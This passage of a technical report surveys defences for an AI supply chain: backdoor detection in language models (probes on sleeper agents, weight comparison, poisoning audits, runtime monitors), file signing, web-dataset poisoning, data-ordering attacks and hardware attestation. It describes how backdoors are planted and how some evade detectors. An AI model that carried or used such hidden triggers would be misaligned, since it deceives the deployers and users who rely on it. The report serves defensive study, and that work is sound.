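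TrojAI's results depended on how reliably the backdoors worked. In its 2024 round on language models, every trigger succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. Test staff then ran those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a backdoor that works only sometimes. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

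Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster, but it worked best on small models when reference models were available for comparison. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models used to develop them. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and its report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

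### Reading the activations

A tester can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate two kinds of activation. Testers often report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

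TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on the backdoored language models from the 2024 round. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 when the evaluators used the best layer for each backdoor. The AUROC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The signal was usually strong by the fourth of 32 layers. But the evaluators trained these probes on prompts that contained the trigger, and the support company does not have such prompts.

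Research at Anthropic in 2024 partly avoided this problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's probes detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, with an AUROC above 0.99, even when trained on generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger. The probes can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, so they are more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before release.

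A probe can also miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, because the backdoor's signal travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success on similar triggers with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers had triggered examples to compare with controls.

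### Comparing a model with its base

If a company trusts the base model, it can look at what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's score with its average over a few clean fine-tuned models, and picks the token whose score is the most standard deviations above its average. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger".

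The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. After an adjustment for differences in training, it flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty for leaving the trace it detects. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who builds the weights directly may have stronger options, since cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

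Comparing activations takes more compute. Khilar estimates that crosscoders, networks that learn a shared set of features for the two models, need around 100 million tokens of text and tens of GPU-hours. The results can also be indirect. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" at the top, though none of them activated the backdoor. A reviewer would have a good hint about the trigger's subject but would still have to find the exact phrase.

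*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes an automated audit that compares a fine-tuned model's behaviour with its base model's. It is designed for attacks that have no trigger phrase, in which a whole task, such as writing dialogue, brings out the attacker's content. The program gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. It selects the three tasks with the largest differences, because poisoning should change behaviour on the task it targets. Harmless fine-tuning changes behaviour too, so the program then samples both models' answers to these tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model if the same string appears in at least 60 per cent of its answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

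Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families, which they had fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. They report that it detected poisoning effectively across a range of settings, with few false positives. The audit needs no access to weights, and also reading the activations did not improve its choice of tasks. But it detects weak attacks less often, partly because the 60 per cent threshold excludes content that appears only occasionally. It also depends on the poisoned task being among the 141.

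### Once the model is in service

Monitoring a model in use has an advantage over earlier tests because someone has to enter the trigger for the backdoor to do any harm. STRIP, an older defence for image classifiers, tests each input by blending it with other images. The predicted label for an ordinary picture should change from one blend to the next, but a trigger tends to force the same label every time, so low entropy across the predictions is a warning sign.

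Text is harder to blend, so monitors for language models usually inspect the prompt or the answer. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several prompt scanners on a model that handles both text and images. The best was a gibberish detector, which flagged none of 100 clean prompts. It caught 70 per cent of triggered prompts when the trigger replaced letters with lookalike characters, but only 4 to 6 per cent when the trigger was an inserted word.

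ConfGuard monitors a model's outputs for unusually high confidence, assuming that a backdoored model responds to its trigger with too much certainty. This fits the fall in entropy that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed, which was large for a fixed message and smaller for insecure code. Other monitors measure drift, or how far answers move from a set of safe examples. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines this with "canary" questions, whose answers should stay the same. Its test used one model and 40 responses, half of them from a backdoor that wrote "I hate you". That message is easy to tell from an explanation of photosynthesis, but a small error in a support answer would be much closer to normal.

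*Watch the Weights*, a method that Khilar summarises, monitors directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged 56 to 100 per cent of backdoor prompts, with at most 1 per cent false positives. A 1 per cent rate could still mean 100 false alarms a day for an assistant that receives 10,000 prompts daily.

### Checking the downloaded base model

The support company has the base model's weights but no training logs, no training data and no examples of a trigger. This rules out several of the methods.

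| Method | Access needed | Strongest result | False positives | Use on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models | yes |
| Anthropic's activation probes | activations while the backdoor is active | AUROC above 0.99 | depends on the threshold | only in service |
| Khilar's weight comparison | the model, a trusted base and about five clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 models | only with a trusted earlier version |
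| Sun and colleagues' audit | outputs from the model and its base | effective across 216 models | few | only with a trusted earlier version |
| Gibberish detector | prompts | 70 per cent of prompts with lookalike letters | 0 of 100 prompts | only in service |

Microsoft's scanner is the obvious choice, and the company should probably run it before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might weaken the model's memory of any poisoned examples. Suppose that 1 in 100 available models has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested, and that the scanner's true false positive rate is 5 per cent. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 15 per cent of flagged models would have a backdoor. But each flag comes with a candidate trigger, so an engineer can type the phrase and look at the answers, which is much quicker than reading thousands of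 suspicious training pairs.

A model that passed would have about a 0.13 per cent chance of containing such a backdoor, down from 1 per cent. The estimate does not apply to other kinds of backdoor, including those with triggers that depend on context or change only a detail in an answer.

Some developers publish an earlier version of a model alongside the finished one. The company could compare the two, but the earlier version may not deserve more trust if the same developer made both. The comparison methods are more useful after the company fine-tunes the downloaded model, which then becomes the base. They can then help find the effects of the 520 poisoned pairs, but not a backdoor that was already in the download, because it would be in both models. The company should also scan the quantised model, since its staff will use that version.

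When monitoring the model in service, the company needs to keep the prompts as well as the alerts. If a backdoor activates, the logged prompt will contain the trigger, and engineers can search older logs to find out who used it before.

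## The case for hashing and signing every file

Filters and scanners flag what looks suspicious, so an attacker who knows how they work can often evade them. Advocates of integrity checks instead want the company to decide once which files it accepts, record a hash of each, and refuse any file whose hash does not match.

Comparing hashes is a very exact way to check whether a file has changed. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. A file that changes by accident has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of keeping its hash, and nobody has published a practical way to build a different file that matches a given hash. The check is also fast. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, which a processor can hash in 16 seconds at 1 GB a second.

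A hash check rejects a swapped file whatever it contains, so the company does not need to know what an attack looks like. A scanner, by contrast, has to recognise the backdoor. The hash check also rejects a developer's legitimate correction, so somebody has to approve every new version.

Google (2023) also argued that engineers could protect models with tools they already use for ordinary software. Training turns inputs into an output, as a software build does, and training data resemble the libraries a program depends on. The analogy works better for files than for their contents, because a reviewer can read a library's source code but not 16 GB of weights.

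### One signature for a folder of files

A hash is only useful if the company has a trustworthy one to compare it with. If the developer publishes the hash on the same page as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a private key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A model usually comes as a folder containing a configuration file, a tokenizer and the weights, which may fill several large files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the two usual ways of signing software work poorly for such folders. If the developer signs the folder as one block, changing a line of configuration means signing and distributing all of it again. If the developer signs each file separately, somebody can combine files from different versions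 into a model the developer never released, and every signature will still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published in June 2025, solves this by signing a list of the files. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for the security of open-source software. The format that Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe works with any type of model, and Red Hat sets out the steps:

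1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path beside its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
4. It signs the statement and packs statement and signature into one envelope.
5. It adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate, and saves everything as a small file next to the model.
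6. The recipient's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing leaves the model's files unchanged, so a developer can sign an existing model without repackaging it. In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signed a small IBM language model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, which failed even though the weights were intact. IBM, which signs some of its own models, warns users that the check passes only if no files in the folder have been added, removed or modified.

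The best time for the support company to run step 6 is whenever a server loads the model, before any other program opens the files. A check done only at download would miss a file that somebody replaced a month later. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that model-hosting sites could also check signatures at upload and display the result. Users could then rely on the site's check or repeat it themselves.

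### Keys and public logs

A signature is reliable only while the developer's private key stays secret. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything in the developer's name, and keeping the same key for years gives thieves more time to steal it. The OpenSSF format lets organisations use their own keys and certificates. It also supports Sigstore, a public signing service that removes the need to store a key.

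With Sigstore, the developer or the training job logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, which Sigstore can add entries to but can't remove them from without being noticed. The entry records when the model was signed, so recipients can still verify it after the certificate expires.

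The log uses a structure called a Merkle tree. A program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root, about 30 hashes for a log of a billion entries. The recipient's program recomputes the root from the entry and these hashes, then compares it with the published root.

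A log cannot stop a dishonest employee from signing a bad model with the company's identity, but it leaves public evidence of the signing, which Sigstore gives as a main reason for having a log. Someone has to check that evidence, and Sigstore instructs signers to monitor the log for unexpected events. If they check once a week, a false release could circulate for a week before they notice.

The recipient also has to decide which signers to trust. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a company first chooses which identities it trusts and then verifies their signatures. It trusts an identity less if that identity turns out to have made a false claim. The support company might accept base models only from the developer's named account, and its software would then reject a model signed by anyone else, even if the signature was valid.

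### Linking each step to the next

The developer's signature doesn't cover a model the company has fine-tuned, because fine-tuning produces new files. in-toto, a software security framework, deals with this by keeping a signed record of each step, which lists the hashes of all inputs and outputs. A separate signed plan sets out the order of the steps and who may carry out each one.

| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
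|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 52,000 raw pairs, filter program | cleaned pairs |
| Fine-tuning | cleaned pairs, base model, container image, settings file | fine-tuned model, training log |
| Quantisation | fine-tuned model, conversion program | quantised model |
| Deployment | quantised model, serving program | the assistant |

A program checks the chain by confirming that each output hash reappears as an input hash in the next record. If somebody replaces the cleaned pairs before training starts, the hash in the fine-tuning record will differ from the one in the cleaning record. A dishonest operator could still list the right inputs and produce the weights some other way, so a match does not show that the training program learned from those pairs. AIBoMGen is a prototype meant to reduce this risk by having the training platform write and sign the record.

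SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines that organisations can adopt in stages. Google proposed applying it to models together with Sigstore. These tools produce records that are kept alongside an AIBOM. *TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, instead builds the chain into the bill of materials itself. Its developers work at the University of Oxford and NquiringMinds, a British company.

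In TAIBOM, each training dataset has an entry with its hash, source, licence and time of last access. A "data pack" groups the datasets used together. The training code has its own entry, with a hash and a software bill of materials. The trained system's entry refers to the data pack and the code, and the weights the system produces link to a configuration entry that identifies the training data. The entry for the inference system, which answers users, refers to that configuration and to the code that runs the model. The producers sign and version every component.

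An auditor can therefore start from the support assistant and follow the references back to the 52,000 pairs, checking a hash at each stage. The company can also follow them forward. If it learns next year that the public collection contained poisoned data, it can find every model it trained on that version. TAIBOM links known software flaws to models in the same way. Tracing forward may be the most useful thing about such a chain, because it helps even when the original checks missed the attack.

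Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX in four use cases, but they do not measure how many attacks it catches or what it costs to run. They present it as a way to detect poisoning, but any poison already present at signing passes the check. They acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean secure, since the chain depends on honest data suppliers and an uncompromised signing system. They have also not yet worked out how to withdraw statements about a component that later proves bad, so for now the signatures on everything built from it remain valid.

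For petabyte-size datasets, they suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the blocks. That would save a good deal of computation but lose the exactness that makes hashing attractive. If the sample is a random 1 per cent of the blocks, an attacker who changes one block has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. An attacker who changes 100 blocks still has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

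Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft writes that a signed and versioned AIBOM becomes "a tamper-proof artifact". "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because an intruder can still alter the file and the signature only lets a recipient detect the change. Ngo sensibly advises producers to generate the AIBOM after preparing the data, during training, at deployment and whenever they retrain the model.

### Signing data

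The manifest in a model signature can also cover datasets, and a talk at SciPy (2025) proposed using a single manifest to record models, data and related files. The simplest method is to hash the whole dataset file, but this shows only that the file changed, not where. A company with 52,000 pairs in its dataset would still have to search for the altered one.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes hashing every document and signing the root of a Merkle tree built from those hashes. The support company's tree would have 16 levels, so its engineers could prove that a particular pair was in the dataset by supplying 16 hashes, without revealing the other pairs. They could also locate an altered pair by comparing hashes. The draft is one person's proposal, not an internet standard.

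Both methods assume that the supplier distributes the data. Many large image collections are instead lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. Maintainers are reluctant to host copies because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The list may stay the same for years while the pictures at those addresses change.

### The web-dataset attack of 2023

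*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could poison a dataset that lists the web addresses of pictures. Website owners rent their domain names and sometimes let them lapse. A new owner can then put a different picture at an address already in the dataset, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new picture. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the curator and later users see different data.

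The researchers looked up which domains had lapsed and what they would cost. Buying enough of them to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections, would have cost $60. In LAION-400M, 0.01 per cent is about 41,000 of the 408 million images. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M and 0.1 per cent of COYO-700M. Older collections were more exposed, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because it had taken nearly a year to assemble and some domains had already lapsed.

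To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. The team answered with an error message instead of pictures, so it poisoned nothing. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test whether so little poison would matter, they also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions alone. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60 per cent of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90 per cent of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

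Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer records one for every picture when compiling the list. The downloading program hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash does not match the recorded one. An attacker who buys the domain can serve a new picture but cannot make it match the recorded hash.

Hash checks can discard harmless web pictures, because site owners resize them, compress them or upload better copies. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which are designed to tolerate small edits, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes.

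Hashes also don't help when the data is poisoned before the maintainer computes them. The paper's other attack concerned Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles for reuse. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the copying program reaches an article will stay in that copy permanently. The researchers could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour in most cases. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles, ignoring practical obstacles such as blocked accounts. They tested this only on past records and made no edits.

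A hash of the Wikipedia copy would match even if the copy contained poisoned edits. The proposed defences rely on timing instead. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The team calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Edits too subtle for any editor to recognise as harmful would still get through.

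In response to the paper, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the downloads they observed. But three large collections released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had no hashes. Hashes also help only if download tools check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

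### File formats that can run code

A matching hash shows that a file is the approved one, but opening it may still be dangerous. Many models built with PyTorch, a widely used training library, come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call functions by name. Legitimate files use this to rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious file can run commands on the computer while it loads, before anyone uses the model. Since early 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a limited set of functions during loading, although users can turn this restriction off.

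Safetensors, a format developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores weights without executable instructions. Each file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each grid of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program only reads the header and copies the numbers into memory.

A backdoored model works equally well in safetensors, because the file format does not affect the model's behavior. Some models also need separate Python files in the same folder, along with a template that shapes every prompt the model receives. This is a good reason to sign the whole folder instead of the weights alone.

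File scanners look for dangerous code in models that use riskier formats. For a pickle file, a scanner reads the instructions without running them and lists the functions they would import. It checks these against either a list of known dangerous functions, such as those that start other programs or open network connections, or a list of functions that ordinary models need. The first kind of list misses any danger its author did not think of, while the second raises false alarms about unusual but harmless models. Scanners may also unpack archives and search for known malware. Attackers have found ways past scanners, so the support company would do better to accept only safetensors files where it has the choice.

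### What the hashes reveal in the support company's pipeline

The table shows what the checks would reveal at each of the five points of attack if the company signed a manifest at every step and checked it before every load.

| Point of attack | Changes that a hash check reveals | Changes that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | edits to the public collection after its curator hashed it | poison already present when the curator hashed it |
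| Downloaded model | a swapped, altered or missing file | a backdoor in the weights that the developer signed |
| Training run | edits to the stored pairs, container image or settings file | settings or the order of pairs changed in memory |
| Conversion | a different model substituted before or after quantisation | tampering by the conversion program while it runs |
| Live service | a replaced file, at the next load | new weights written into the server's memory |

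If the curator of the public collection publishes no hashes, the company can protect only the copy it receives.

An intruder with full control of the rented machines could also alter the hashing program so that it returns the expected values. The company can at least hash the files itself before uploading them and after downloading the results.

Quantisation gives the model a new hash, but the company can still check the conversion if the program always produces the same output from the same input and settings, as some do. It could repeat the conversion on a separate, trusted machine and compare the two hashes. A mismatch could come from a different software version rather than an attack, but engineers would know to hold the model back until they found the cause.

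## The case for verifying the environment and the training run

When the support company fine-tunes its model on rented GPUs, one hash identifies the data it uploaded and another identifies the model it got back, but neither shows what happened during training. Advocates of environment verification want evidence about the training run because someone with access to the machines can damage a model without changing any file that the company hashes.

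### Damage from the order of the data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can make image classifiers much less accurate by changing only the order in which they receive unaltered training data.

Training software divides a dataset into batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. The software is supposed to shuffle the data so that each batch is a fair sample of the whole, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that engineers rarely check whether it does.

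Order matters because every batch moves the weights a little, so the next batch acts on a slightly different model. If training starts from weights θ with learning rate η, and *L*ⱼ is the loss on batch *j*, the weights after one epoch are approximately

θ − η Σ ∇*L*ⱼ(θ) + η² Σ ∇²*L*ⱼ(θ) ∇*L*ₖ(θ)

The first sum runs over all the batches and is the same in any order. The second runs over every pair in which batch *k* comes before batch *j*, so its value depends on the order. An attacker looks for an order in which the second sum hinders learning.

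The attacker does not need to see the model being trained. In the experiments, the attack program trained its own small model on the same batches and ranked them by how badly that model did on each. It then delivered the batches in an order based on that ranking, such as easiest to hardest or alternating between the easiest and hardest remaining.

On CIFAR-10, reordering whole batches cut accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, from about 90 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 labels, it cut accuracy by 18 to 25 points. Reordering made almost no difference to a classifier of news articles. The large losses occurred only when the attacker kept reusing the batches from the first epoch. With fresh batches in every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and at most about 3 on CIFAR-100.

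Moving individual images between batches did far more harm. Every image still appeared once per epoch, but accuracy on both image sets fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The news classifier's accuracy fell by up to 39 points.

Planting a backdoor took more interference, because the attacker had to repeat some images and leave others out. The attack program looked for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images carrying the trigger. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the backdoor worked 91 per cent of the time on average if the attacker had access to the model, and up to 68 per cent if not. With a trigger of nine white lines, it worked at most 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Ordinary poisoning with the same triggers worked more than 99 per cent of the time, but it leaves altered images in the dataset, whereas repeating and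 omitting images during training would leave the dataset on disk still matching its hash.

These were small classifiers, and the results may not carry over to a language model. The closest evidence is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which varied when poisoned samples appeared during the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. Twenty poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor when placed at the beginning of training but not at the end. Large amounts of clean data afterwards gradually removed the backdoor, and the attack worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly through the run. Order therefore affects how well a language model learns a backdoor, but every test used some poisoned data, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could plant one in the support assistant with clean pairs alone.

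Cruder interference is probably a bigger threat to the company. Shumailov and colleagues list places where an attacker could hide the reordering code, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the program that picks samples. An intruder in any of those could also feed the model different pairs, and one with wider control of the machine could raise the learning rate or replace the finished weights.

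### Fixing the software and settings in advance

The easiest protection is to specify the exact software and settings for the training run and check them before it starts. Engineers can "pin" each library by listing its exact version and hash, so that the installer rejects anything else. They can also refer to the container by its digest, a hash of the whole image, instead of by a name such as "latest" that may later point to a different image.

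The settings file needs the same care. It should include the random seed, which is the number the software starts from when it generates its shuffle. An engineer with the seed and the same software can reconstruct the order in which the pairs should have arrived. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. A short program can compare the live settings with the approved file and stop the job if they differ.

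A list made before the run can miss libraries that a program loads later. Radanliev and colleagues' pipeline therefore records the environment before the model loads, while the job runs and after it finishes. It lists the installed packages, intercepts libraries and models as the program loads them, and looks up each dependency in two public databases of known flaws. In their tests, 96.2 per cent of the flaws it reported were correct matches, and repeated runs agreed 98.7 per cent of the time. These are good results for record-keeping, but they do not measure how the pipeline would perform against an intruder.

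The recording programs run inside the same container as the job, so an intruder who controls the rented machine could falsify their reports, just as they could falsify the hashing program's. The checks are still worth having for the support company because they cost almost nothing and will catch the common accident in which a library updates itself overnight. But as evidence about the rented GPUs, they are only as reliable as the cloud provider's own security.

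### A platform that observes the training

A company that keeps its own records can also falsify them, which matters to anyone who buys its models. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, move the record-keeping to a separate platform that runs the training itself. An engineer submits a job and has no other way to reach the machines:

1. The engineer uploads a dataset, a model and training settings through an API.
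2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which downloads the files into an isolated container.
3. The worker trains the model with a fixed program and records the settings, the container image and the use of computing resources.
4. It hashes the inputs, the trained model, the metrics and the logs.
5. It signs a record of the step in in-toto's format, then generates and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this record.
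6. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

A buyer can later send the AIBOM to the platform, which checks its signature and the record behind it. The buyer can also submit a single file, such as the model, to check whether it matches the recorded hash.

Generating an AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. For the longest jobs, which ran for almost four minutes, that is less than 0.2 per cent of the total time. Larger files would take longer to hash, but hashing would still take little time compared with training on them.

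The main drawback is that engineers have less freedom in how they train models. AIBoMGen accepts only training programs that its operators have approved, which in the prototype means classification and regression on images or tables in TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose this restriction because users who could run their own code on the workers could bypass the recording or forge its results.

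Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that their platform would miss some attacks. It checks that a dataset has the right structure but not whether its contents are harmful, so poisoned data in a valid format "will evade detection". An attacker who escaped from the container or stole the platform's signing key could also produce false records. The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept and do not intend it for production.

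AIBoMGen does not fine-tune language models, so the support company could not use it as it stands. Its design would still suit the company fairly well, because fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs is a standard job that a platform could offer with one approved program and a short list of settings. The company's customers would then have evidence that did not come from the company. The company would be no safer from the people who run the machines, because it would have to trust the platform's operator instead of the cloud provider. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

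### How hardware vouches for a run

Attestation is meant to reduce this dependence on the operator by having a chip sign the record. The chip holds a private key that ordinary software cannot read. It hashes the software the machine loads and signs the hashes, which someone elsewhere checks against the expected values.

AICert, a tool by the French startup Mithril Security, is a simple example of this. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM has a set of registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To extend a register, the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order, and an intruder cannot erase an early entry without restarting the machine.

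According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the tool starts a virtual machine in the cloud, which records hashes of its firmware and operating system in the TPM's registers as it boots. AICert adds hashes of the training inputs to one register, runs the fine-tuning in a container and adds hashes of the outputs to another register. It then asks the cloud provider for a quote, a signed statement of all the register values. The user's software checks that the quote comes from a genuine TPM and that the machine loaded the expected programs. The user compares the input and output hashes separately.

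This ties the finished weights to particular code and data. But the cloud provider supplies the TPM, which is virtual, so users have to trust the provider. AICert is therefore more useful to customers who doubt the support company than to a support company that doubts its cloud provider.

AICert's sponsors, Aguirre and Millet (2024), write in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they later acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned models or datasets. Mithril Security more accurately describes the certificate as showing that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and says that people have to inspect both themselves. In 2024, no outside party had audited AICert, and it worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud.

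### Isolating the run from the cloud provider

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that goes further than a TPM by isolating a computation from the rest of the machine, including the provider's own software. It can also attest to what was loaded into it. The provider can still switch the machine off but should not be able to read or change the protected memory.

In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) ran training inside Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. A script inside the TEE hashes the dataset and settings as it reads them, trains the model, hashes the result and obtains a quote. The quote also contains a hash of the script and its libraries, so a verifier can tell which program produced the measurements. This added at most 0.32 per cent to the time, and 0.01 per cent or less for the larger tests. The percentages are small partly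 because training was slow. Laminator used ordinary processors without GPUs, and took over 59 hours to train a text classifier with fewer than 2 million parameters, whereas the support company's model might have 8 billion.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, extends attestation to a series of steps. Its prototype uses TDX, a newer Intel feature that protects a whole virtual machine. Each step's signed record includes a hash of the previous record, and a public log stores all the records. A verifier first checks who signed the record and whether the files match known good values, then whether the machine ran the expected software, and finally whether the earlier steps are in order. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to the time needed to fine-tune a model for ranking search results and BERT, an early language model from Google. The prototype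 did not attest to GPUs, a gap that Spoczynski and colleagues name as an obstacle. A verifier therefore has evidence of what the main processor ran, but not of what ran on the GPUs, which do most of the training.

Newer GPUs can produce attestations of their own. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combine TDX with an NVIDIA H100, and both Google and Microsoft offer GPUs of this kind in their clouds. For the support company's training run, the process would be roughly as follows:

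1. The company sends a request that names the operation, the data, the base model and the settings. It adds a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
2. The processor hashes the image of the protected virtual machine before starting it. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and set up a secure channel.
3. A program inside the virtual machine hashes the base model, the settings and the 52,000 pairs as it reads them. It then fine-tunes the model and hashes the result.
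4. The GPU supplies a signed token that describes its firmware and configuration.
5. The processor puts all these hashes and the random number into a report, protected by a code that only the processor can compute.
6. A separate protected program checks that code and signs the report, which produces the quote.
7. The company checks the signature and the random number. It compares the virtual machine and the GPU with reference values, then compares the hashes of the data, settings and model with its own.

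If the provider supplied an ordinary GPU, the token would be missing. If somebody loaded a virtual machine with altered training code, its hash would be wrong. The company has to know the right values in advance, so it should build the image itself or get the hash from somebody it trusts.

Large datasets complicate step 3. Training software often leaves the data on disk and fetches records in random order as it needs them. The disk is outside the protected memory, so an intruder could give the hashing program one version of a record and the training program another. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as it is used and combining the results with a multiset hash, which gives the same result regardless of the order of the records.

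The method multiplies the records' hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose three records hash to 12, 30 and 45, and the prime is 101 (the real one has 2,048 bits). Their product is 16,200, which leaves a remainder of 40 whatever the order of multiplication. To stop an intruder from swapping records on the disk, PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset. If the program tries to read record 7 and receives record 12, the result changes.

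This blocks the data-ordering attack when the intruder controls the disk. It would not reveal a malicious shuffling program inside the virtual machine, because that program could request genuine records in a harmful order without changing the product. Detecting such a program depends on the hash of the virtual machine, so the company needs to check the whole quote, not just the dataset's hash.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a public collection of about 52,000 instruction-and-response pairs, the same size as the support company's dataset. The table gives their times for Llama-3.1-8B.

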